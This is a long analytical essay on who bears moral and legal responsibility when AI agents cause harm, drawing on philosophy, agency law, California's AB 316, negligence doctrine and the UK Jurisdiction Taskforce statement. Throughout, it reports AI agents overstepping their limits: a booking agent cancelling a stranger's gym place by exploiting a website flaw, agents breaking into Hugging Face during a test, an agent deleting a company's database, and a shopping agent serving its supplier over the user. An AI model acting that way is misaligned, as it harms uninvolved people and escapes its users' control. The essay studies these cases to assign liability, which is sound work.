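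Lauwaert and Oimann's second argument is that the purposes of blame can be served in other ways. An engineer can stop a system from repeating a mistake without anyone being blamed, and a funeral can honor a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. The point about engineers is sound but incomplete, because someone must have a reason to make the repair, and the prospect of blame is one such reason. The funeral example is less convincing. Sparrow holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened, which a funeral does not tell them.

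### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, grants that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible in any sense. On this view, the five-step argument shows at most that nobody is blameworthy, which is weaker than its conclusion.

Goetze's model is the way people answer for others close to them. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents are expected to apologize, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. They did not pour the gravy, but something would be wrong with parents who just scolded the child and went on eating. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear how far a person's own agency is involved in what someone or something else does, and it gives that person reasons to take on some of the duties a wrongdoer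 would have.

Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and goals and decide when training is finished. Their professional role adds to this, since they are often best placed to anticipate and correct harm. When a system does harm, they should apologize, explain what happened, offer compensation where possible and try to prevent it from happening again. Goetze extends entanglement to users, and Bird's behavior fits the account well. He told his agent to give the stranger's place back and then had it report the flaw, as a decent person might whether or not they were at fault.

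The theory is weaker on how much each person owes. Goetze ties the strength of the duty to how central the connection is to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children's acts than citizens owe for their state's. For software, this seems to mean that an engineer who loves the work owes victims more than a colleague who does it only for the salary. The theory also leaves unclear how to divide the duty between Bird, who used the agent once for an errand, and a developer whose model serves many people he will never meet. If a company declines to apologize or explain, the victim cannot use a moral duty to force it to.

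### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than the deflationists and argues that some gaps are good. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important. People may tell themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and bear the psychological strain. Danaher suggests that passing the choice to a machine is less of a burden than passing it to another person, because nobody else has to bear that strain. People get this benefit only if they accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. Like the deflationists, Danaher can accept all five steps of the argument.

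The argument is most plausible in cases such as allocating scarce hospital beds, where any decision will wrong someone. Even there, the hospital chose to use the machine and must be able to defend that choice. Few of the harms that agents caused in 2026 were of this kind. A gym's waiting list and a rental firm's bookings, for example, involved no painful decisions that people needed to be spared.

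### Whether talk of autonomy is an excuse

One could also deny step 4 and blame the machine. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards and penalties shape behavior, may be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that retraining a model is more like retraining a dangerous dog than blaming a person. Either way, the developer's responsibility is still an open question. Whether the law should place duties on agents is a separate matter.

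Critics suspect that such talk mainly helps the people who build the machines. Donald Gotterbarn, whom Goetze cites, accused those who hold computers responsible of "side-stepping" their own responsibility. Joanna Bryson, according to Lauwaert and Oimann, insists that autonomous systems are only tools. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent, because if a weapon makes genuine decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it does not, the decisions belong to the people behind it. On this view, a machine cannot make enough of its own choices to excuse its makers without becoming responsible itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to avoid the word "autonomy" because it starts philosophical disputes that do little to clarify who is responsible.

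The suspicion that talk of autonomous agents draws attention away from people's decisions is often justified. Descriptions of the Hugging Face attackers as "rogue" agents, for example, draw attention away from how OpenAI had set up the test. But calling an agent a tool does not settle who is to blame for what it does. People can be blameless when a tool fails, and using that word does not make an agent's actions easier to foresee.

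### A careful developer and an unforeseen act

The hardest case for all of these replies is one where a developer did everything anyone could reasonably ask, but an agent still caused serious harm in a way no one had imagined. The developer had tested its model thoroughly, warned users about known weaknesses, monitored the agents and fixed problems promptly.

Tracing identifies no earlier choice that was unreasonable. On the comparison with bridges, the harm is an accident. On Goetze's account, the developer must apologize, explain and make amends despite not being to blame. Even if the critics are right that the agent was only a tool, the developer is no more blameworthy. So in this case, none of these replies refutes Matthias's argument about blame. They also do not establish how much care a developer must take to be in this position, or what the victim can demand if the developer offers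 nothing.

Such cases may be rarer than the philosophical literature suggests. In most of the incidents of 2026, someone had missed a warning, granted too much access or misconfigured a network. A more common problem may be what Danaher calls attenuation, in which someone is at fault but their fault is small compared with the harm. An engineer who misconfigures a test deserves some blame, but perhaps less than someone who deliberately breaks into three organizations.

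An excuse of this kind also weakens once the behavior is known. Before July 2026, a developer might reasonably have failed to expect that hundreds of agents would join an attack started by a few. METR has since shown how readily they did, and the next developer who connects large numbers of agents should know this. New models may misbehave in new ways, so the responsibility gap could close for one kind of act and open for another.

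### Blame and compensation

A victim who can blame nobody may still be compensated. Danaher's 2016 paper distinguishes the retribution gap from a compensation gap, in which the victim has a loss that nobody is legally required to cover. The compensation gap is much easier to close. Strict liability can close it, and so can vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong. A social insurance fund could pay victims without anyone having to decide who was responsible.

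None of these measures makes anyone deserve blame. Strict liability applies even if the defendant did nothing wrong, so Goetze objects that it solves a different problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that compensation may be a weak incentive for a company that can easily afford it, and that liability rules do not cover risky behavior that has caused no provable harm. These are reasons to want more than compensation, but compensation is still worth having, because a car-rental firm that has lost a weekend's bookings can use the money whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

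After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for compensation and a full record of the attack. A legal rule could require OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face even if nobody at OpenAI was to blame. But OpenAI could pay the full amount without explaining the attack.

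## Treating an agent's acts as the acts of whoever it works for

Merchants have long sent other people to buy and sell for them, and courts developed agency law to decide when a merchant is bound by what those people did. If courts could apply these rules to software, Andrew Bird would be liable for his AI agent's acts much as an employer is liable for an employee's, and nobody would need to decide whether he was at fault.

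### How the rules work for people

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules in a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, although it does not bind them. Agency begins when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Standing to benefit from someone's work does not by itself make a person their principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a sponsor had given $8,000 to a website that published an allegedly defamatory email. The sponsor was not liable for the website operator's acts because it had no right to control what he published.

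A principal must honor a contract if the agent had actual authority to make it, meaning that the agent reasonably believed, from what the principal had said or done, that the principal wanted it. This authority can cover things the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to spend that much, since the boss had stressed the urgency and set no limit on the price.

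Apparent authority protects the people an agent deals with. If something the principal did leads them reasonably to believe the agent has authority, the principal must honor the contract even if the agent had none. In a 1917 case that DeMott describes, Thomas Edison's record company had told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on the revenue from each recital. The agent promised them unconditional pay, as was normal in the music business, and the court held the company to the promise. But in 2006 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to make a company pay for railcars bought by a man who merely had an email address at its domain. The judge pointed out that otherwise a night watchman with a company address could commit the firm to the same contracts as its president.

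A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Someone who learns that an agent bought a sofa without permission, and then puts it in the living room, has probably ratified the purchase.

In tort, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which is wider than their authority. If a delivery driver speeds against his employer's orders and hits a pedestrian, he is still doing the employer's work, so the employer has to compensate the pedestrian, however carefully it chose and trained him. The employer avoids liability only if the driver had gone off on business entirely his own, known as a "frolic". The rule covers workers when the employer has the right to control how they work, so a homeowner is not normally liable for an independent plumber's carelessness.

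### Where software does not fit

According to DeMott, a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense because it has no legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms takes the same view of AI under English law. A program also cannot consent to the relationship. Bird's agent, for example, did not agree to work for him and could not have resigned.

The rules that keep human agents within their authority also depend on being able to sue them, a threat that does not deter software that owns nothing. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on a courier but spends $150, and who may have to pay the extra $50. Human agents also implicitly promise the people they deal with that they have authority, and those people can sue an agent who lacks it.

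Vicarious liability fails for the more basic reason that it requires a wrong by someone other than the principal. A careless driver breaches his own duty to the pedestrian, but an AI agent owes no duties, so there is no breach for which its principal could be vicariously liable. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI over the July break-in, it would have had to show that OpenAI itself did something wrong or rely on a rule that requires no wrong.

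Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law is useful for AI only as an analogy. They want engineers to use it as a list of harms to prevent, and they worry that treating software as a legal agent could lead to software gaining legal personality and shielding the companies behind it from liability. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that courts should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that has to pay for its human writers' mistakes, but not for its software's, would have a reason to replace the writers even if the software were worse.

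### Treating the agent as a tool

Courts can often reach the same result without agency law. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, so that its user counts as the sender of whatever it sends. This holds even if the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The user also can't argue that the program was on a frolic, as an employer can when an employee acts for personal reasons outside the job.

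For contracts, this makes it at least as easy to hold the user of software to a deal as the employer of a human agent. For torts, it can leave the victim worse off. If a courier company trains and supervises its riders well and one of them carelessly knocks over a pedestrian, the company pays. If the company replaces the rider with a delivery robot, tests and monitors it equally well, and the robot makes the same mistake, the pedestrian may have to prove that the company or the robot's maker did something wrong. Schneier's worry about incentives therefore applies even if every court rejects the excuse that the software acted alone.

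The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, propose a way around part of this problem. According to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), they separate an AI system's status (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (whose intentions its conduct represents). Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would have a court consider how far the system departed from its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether it invited trust, how well anyone can explain its behavior, and where it was used.

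Lee and colleagues caution that these factors are not yet a legal test. The first factor seems to support opposite conclusions, because an agent's conduct looks more like a deliberate choice the further it departs from its instructions, but that choice also becomes harder to attribute to the user. The proposal could still help with wrongs that require intent, such as fraud, where a defendant might otherwise escape liability because no human had the required intent.

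### Contracts that no person reviewed

The tool approach is most settled in contract law. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without an individual's review. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side knows about it. DeMott notes that the official commentary describes the program as a machine and a tool of the person using it.

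UETA also lets people undo some mistakes. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that 49 states have enacted UETA and that companies cannot contract out of this rule. It interprets the rule as protecting customers from errors by AI agents that shop for them, but adds that a customer who has the chance to correct an error and does nothing has arguably ratified the transaction. The statute, however, refers to an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. That clearly covers a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a store's website, if the site offered no way to correct the number. It is less clear that it covers a shopper whose own agent orders 11.

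In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Countries can also adopt an optional rule that prevents the other party from relying on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. For example, a hotel should realize that something has gone wrong if an agent orders 1,000 rooms for one traveler, but it has no reason to suspect a mistake if the agent books one expensive room.

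In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. But no person at B2C2 had known about the trades when the program made them, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He had included an extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, and Quoine lost. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

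The majority relied on the program being deterministic, so that the same inputs always produced the same trade. This reasoning does not carry over well to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose the agent's price in advance. Mance's approach would be easier to apply, since it does not require finding a person who had the trade in mind.

Payment systems will probably settle many small disputes before they reach a court. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that spent $31.43, including fees, on a dozen eggs. Under the tool approach, the order was the user's, and if the user had given the agent access to an account, the shop could make a good case for apparent authority. But Riedl and Desai point out that a bank can often reverse a charge the customer disputes.

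### Companies that disown their software

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

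The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* said the airline's defense amounted to claiming that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case became famous for this supposed argument, which Schneier presents as what the airline argued. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline denied liability for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives". That would have been a poor defense even if Moffatt had spoken to a human employee. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

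The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision did not make companies automatically liable for whatever their AI does, although it is often cited as if it did. Lee and colleagues add that it does not bind US courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute. Moffatt also had an easier case than most victims of agents, because he was the airline's customer and the airline had chosen to offer him the chatbot.

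A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier compares them to newspaper articles, because the AI rewrites other people's words instead of just pointing to them. If higher courts agree, a company that lets an agent speak to the public in its name will find it hard to argue that the words belong to someone else. The ruling concerns statements, so it helps less when an agent does something like break into a stranger's server.

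In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley used agency law to sue the alleged agent rather than the employers it worked for. He alleged that screening tools from Workday, which supplies hiring software, had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. US discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, and in July 2024 a federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

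PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the screening tool as the employers' agent, but the agent in Mobley's theory was Workday, the tool's vendor. A company can consent to work for an employer and can be sued, so the case avoids the difficulties of treating software as an agent. Mobley's theory also holds the agent liable for its own conduct, whereas vicarious liability holds the principal liable for what the agent does. Other vendors that take over decisions for their customers could face similar claims, but only under statutes that make agents liable for their own conduct.

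### California's AB 316

In California, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule comes from AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

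The statute covers the developer of a model, a company that adapts it and a user who gives it a task, so none of them can avoid liability by blaming the software. But the plaintiff still has to prove a case against each of them. Lee and colleagues stress that the statute creates no strict liability and preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. PYMNTS therefore goes too far in reporting that defendants may not argue that the AI itself caused the harm. A developer can still try to show that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, or that a user had switched off its safeguards.

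Under AB 316, a defendant cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to act on its own, but it may be able to argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments may be hard to separate because a defendant will often offer the same evidence for both. AB 316 probably matters most where a court might otherwise have found that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm, much as a criminal's free choice sometimes does. The plaintiff must still show carelessness or a defect.

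### Whose side the agent is on

A human agent must put the principal's interests first and may not secretly profit from the job. If an agent hired to buy goods for $10,000 gets them for $9,000 and secretly keeps the difference, the principal can sue to recover it. Because of this duty of loyalty, the principal does not have to forbid every possible form of cheating in advance.

An AI agent usually follows instructions from its supplier as well as its user. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the more expensive one because its supplier has a deal with that seller. The user gets what they asked for and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of February 2025, ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and both above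 the user's. They propose training agents to be loyal to users, within the law. That might work, but the supplier does the training and stands to gain from disloyalty, so a duty on the supplier that users can enforce would be more dependable.

Desai and Riedl discuss Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, which also starts from the relationship between principals and agents. Kolt notes that an agent that knows more than its principal is hard to monitor, and finds that the usual legal and economic remedies work poorly for software. He proposes relying on inclusivity, visibility and liability instead. Desai and Riedl object that these ideas are too general for engineers to apply, and that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals while neglecting the people agents deal with. The incidents of 2026 lend some support to the second objection, because many of the people and organizations harmed had never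 used the agent.

The other party to a deal also needs to know who they are dealing with. If a human agent conceals that they are acting for a principal, a seller can hold the agent to the contract. This doesn't help a restaurant when a bot reserves a table to resell and nobody turns up. Riedl and Desai therefore propose that AI agents disclose that they are AI and whom they represent. They expect sellers to get much of this information anyway, because online sellers' systems already require a login and a means of payment.

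A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would turn some of these ideas into legal duties. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill would give people a right to delegate their access to large online platforms to an AI agent. Suppliers of agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules. Their agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records and exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract could waive these duties. A summary of the June draft from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, adds that agents would have to make clear to other websites that they had valid authorization.

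These duties would do much to solve the loyalty problem, since regulators could penalize a supplier whose agent favored sellers who paid. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify when an agent can legally commit its user to a deal, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something unauthorized. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected, the user, the hotel and the supplier would have to resolve the dispute under existing law. The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

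### The fitness class under agency law

Australian law would apply to Bird, but DeMott notes that the basic rules of agency are similar across common-law countries. Bird's instruction to get him into a Pilates class gave the agent authority to make an ordinary booking. If a human assistant had made one, Bird would have had to pay for it, and the tool approach gives the same result. It is less clear that the agent had authority to book beyond the gym's time limit. Bird wanted classes, but a reasonable assistant who noticed the limit would have known that the gym did not want to sell them that far ahead.

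Whether Bird authorized the cancellation depends partly on the order of events, and the accounts conflict. Axios puts the cancellation after Bird's request to move up the list. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which relies on ABC's reporting, puts it before the request, in which case the request cannot have authorized it. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had invited trouble by asking whether the agent could put him first when the system had no legitimate way to do so. This seems harsh even if the question came first, because people often ask receptionists the same thing, and no reasonable receptionist would take it as permission to cancel another customer's place.

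Apparent authority does not help either, because Bird had no right to cancel a stranger's place and so could not have given that right to an agent. A US court applied similar reasoning in March 2026, when it temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts. According to PYMNTS, users had told the agent to log in for them, but the court found that their permission was not enough without Amazon's. The case was before an appeals court in June.

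Bird also did not ratify the cancellation, since he tried to have it undone. If he had welcomed it and taken the stranger's place in the class, a court could more easily have treated the act as his. The agent did ask for approval later, when it had drafted the email reporting the flaw. The Next Web reports that Bird replied, "Yeah, send it." His approval made the email his, and the exchange shows that the agent could have asked him before cancelling.

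Bird might have faced greater liability if he had employed a human assistant who did the same thing. The assistant would have exceeded his authority, but trying to get Bird into the class would probably still have been within the scope of the job. If the cancellation was a tort, Bird would have had to pay for it. Because his assistant was software, there was no employee's tort for which he could be liable. A law like AB 316 would stop him from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but he could still argue that he had no reason to expect a break-in. The stranger could probably recover from Bird only by showing that Bird himself had been careless.

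## Negligence when standards of care are not settled

In common-law countries, negligence is the main way for people to get compensation from someone they have no contract with, as with the stranger whose place Andrew Bird's agent cancelled. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was at fault in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, even though there is no settled standard of good practice.

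### What a victim must prove

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements of negligence in US state courts: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. English courts require much the same elements.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to be careful toward people like the victim. In the United States a judge decides whether one exists, and the test varies by state. Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty, courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there are strong policy reasons against it, and New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu imagines a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure, and a judge might dismiss the case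 before it reached a jury. Abungu wants judges to accept, when deciding whether a duty exists, that personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction is always foreseeable. The developer could still argue later that it had been careful.

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help most victims of the 2026 incidents, who lost data, bookings and staff time. Herbosch notes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that US courts sometimes refuse damages in negligence for purely economic loss. This could defeat a claim by the car-rental firms against the companies behind the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm where a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into a company's servers seems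 an obvious example. The extension would do little for the stranger at the gym, whose loss was tiny.

Breach means failing to take reasonable care. The court judges the conduct of the developer, deployer or user, since the agent owes no duty. If an agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, the court would ask whether a reasonable person would have released that agent, or given it that task with that much access.

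According to Herbosch, developers' two main duties are to build reliable software and to tell people how to use it safely. An error does not prove a breach, because every AI system makes errors and more training eventually costs more than it is worth. Performing worse than a human does not prove a breach either. For deployers, Herbosch asks whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. They should choose an agent that suits the job and supervise it where they can. Where supervision isn't feasible, the question is whether they should have used the agent at all, or kept using it. At PocketOS, for example, a court would look at the access the agent had beforehand.

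Herbosch would also relax the standard slightly for people who oversee repetitive work, because nobody stays alert through hundreds of routine warnings. When an agent constantly asks for permission, a user who clicks "approve" for the two-hundredth time is barely supervising, but a designer who expects close attention every time may be more at fault.

### The exact act or the kind of harm

Arguing that nobody could have foreseen an agent's unplanned route to its goal is usually a weak defense on the question of breach. Abungu explains that most US state courts do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk. Herbosch applies this rule to agents, so only the category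 of harm has to be foreseeable to the deployer.

The defense is stronger on proximate cause, which limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the carelessness. A claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unexpected, or the defendant had no reason to think the victim was at risk. But courts have accepted some very odd chains of events. In one case that Abungu cites, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash, and the court still found the injury foreseeable.

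The outcome of a negligence claim therefore depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the risk. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Experts often warn about such failures, but predicting which one will happen is extremely hard. Lior argues that courts should describe the risk in general terms, because AI companies know about the problem and sell their systems anyway.

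However, as with moral blame, if the harm is described too generally, every harm counts as foreseeable. Herbosch avoids this by tying the harm to the system's task, such as a crash for a driving system or a misread scan for a diagnostic system. This works for systems with one narrow purpose, but Herbosch accepts that it may stop working as agents become more autonomous, and Bird's errand suggests that it already has. For general-purpose agents, the systems they can access are probably a better guide to foreseeable harm than their task. Someone who lets an agent act on a shared booking system can foresee that it might change other people's bookings, even if they cannot foresee how.

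Abungu adds that developers should not be able to use unpredictability as a defense, because they chose complex models that perform better over simpler ones that people can inspect, such as decision trees. This is a fair answer to a developer who treats unpredictability as outside their control. But nobody knows how to build a capable agent out of decision trees, so the choice was between an unpredictable agent and no agent. Whether it was reasonable to release the agent depends on its benefits and risks.

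Courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, so an act that was unforeseeable can become foreseeable within months. When Bird gave his agent the task in April 2026, an ordinary user could plausibly have said that booking agents were not known for attacking booking systems. That claim became harder to make in August, after ABC News reported the case and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) used it as a warning. It would be hardest for a company that runs agents commercially, because a court would expect such a company to follow this kind of news.

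What a developer privately knows about a risk also counts in deciding whether it was negligent. OpenAI had its own warning signs in May, so in July it could not argue that the risk was not publicly known. Ramakrishnan points out that the prospect of liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer can still be liable for risks it should have known about, but the victim then has to show that a reasonable developer would have investigated.

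### Weighing the cost of a precaution

In 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a US federal appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless after the barge broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the burden and the *reduction* in expected loss:

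B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it.

Suppose a company wants to test how well its agents can hack. All the figures are invented. Isolating the test properly from the internet would cost $200,000. Without isolation, there is a 2% chance that the agents will get out and cause $50 million of damage. Isolation lowers that chance to 0.5%, which reduces the expected loss from $1 million to $250,000. The company would be negligent if it skipped the precaution, because the $750,000 reduction in expected loss is more than the $200,000 cost.

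Suppose instead that the chance of disaster without isolation is only 0.2%, and isolation still removes three quarters of it. The expected saving falls to $75,000, and the company could reasonably skip isolation. The precaution and the possible disaster are the same as before, so whether skipping it is reasonable depends on whether the original risk was 2% or 0.2%.

For most agents, nobody can tell which of those two figures applies. The incident counts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests do not give the probability of a $50 million loss. The size of the loss is not much clearer, since the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face demanded is not a measurement of the damage.

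Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They roughly weigh how likely and how severe the harm was against what the defendant could have done to prevent it, and that is often sufficient. A confirmation prompt before an agent deletes a live database takes a few seconds, so even a tiny risk justifies it. The formula is least helpful for burdensome precautions against rare disasters, such as delaying a model's release for six months of further tests. Negligence claims will therefore be strongest where someone omitted an easy precaution.

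The burden of a precaution also includes the useful work it prevents. Having a person approve every step would catch many harmful actions, but it would also remove most of the reason for using an agent. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability partly because it is more sensitive than the alternatives to the benefits that risky activities bring to other people.

### The UK legal statement

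The most detailed official attempt to apply negligence to AI is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce as a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and six barristers drafted the statement. It is 130 pages long, according to the Law Gazette, and covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that it excludes data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities.

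The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the three features the taskforce considers legally important: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. The definition suits agents well because it depends on how a system behaves rather than how it was built.

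The taskforce concluded that English law can deal with AI harms without a special liability regime. It expects contracts to allocate most losses among the companies that supply and use AI, and negligence to be the main basis for claims where no contract applies.

The developer of a narrow application is more exposed to negligence claims than the developer of a general-purpose model. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough.

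The taskforce also thinks that developers who release updates to fix risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman found this surprising, because it seems to penalize developers for being helpful, but concluded that failing to update would probably be riskier. The taskforce relied on *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal held it at least arguable that open-source developers owed duties to cryptocurrency owners because they actively maintained the code. The court did not find the developers liable, but the case gives the volunteers behind a project like OpenClaw some reason to be cautious.

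**Misuse and autonomous acts.** The taskforce compares a developer whose AI a criminal misuses to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for stabbings. The developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is, however, "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Every published incident narrows that exception by making similar acts more foreseeable.

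It is unclear how this fits with the taskforce's more lenient view of general-purpose models. In Bird's case, Anthropic could say that it had not built Claude to book exercise classes, but running errands on websites is a foreseeable use of a model that developers connect to browsers. It would be harder to decide whether Anthropic could have foreseen in April that its model would exploit flaws in a website to complete an errand. That would depend heavily on what its own tests had shown.

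Law firms have drawn different lessons from the statement. Pinsent Masons reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce acknowledged courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Both can be right, because as a system becomes more autonomous, there are fewer other people to blame, but its acts also become harder to foresee.

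**Deployers and professionals.** A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Some organizations also owe duties that they cannot pass on to a supplier. For example, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool could be liable to an injured patient even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

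Professionals such as doctors and lawyers must meet the standard of competent members of their profession. The taskforce thinks they are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate an AI system properly before using it or to oversee its outputs. They may also be negligent for not using AI, for example if a radiologist does not use a system that would have detected a cancer. The duty of oversight is difficult to apply to an agent that works alone for hours. A lawyer who checks the agent's finished work can correct a wrong figure in a report, but cannot undo an email the agent has already sent to the client's opponent.

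**Causation.** Claimants must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The taskforce thinks this test will usually work for AI, though it can be hard to establish what an opaque system would otherwise have done. In an August 2026 commentary, the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that the final statement gives "material contribution" more attention than the draft did. Where several careless parties each contributed to one harm, and no single contribution was enough or necessary to cause it, a claimant may have to prove only that a party's contribution was material.

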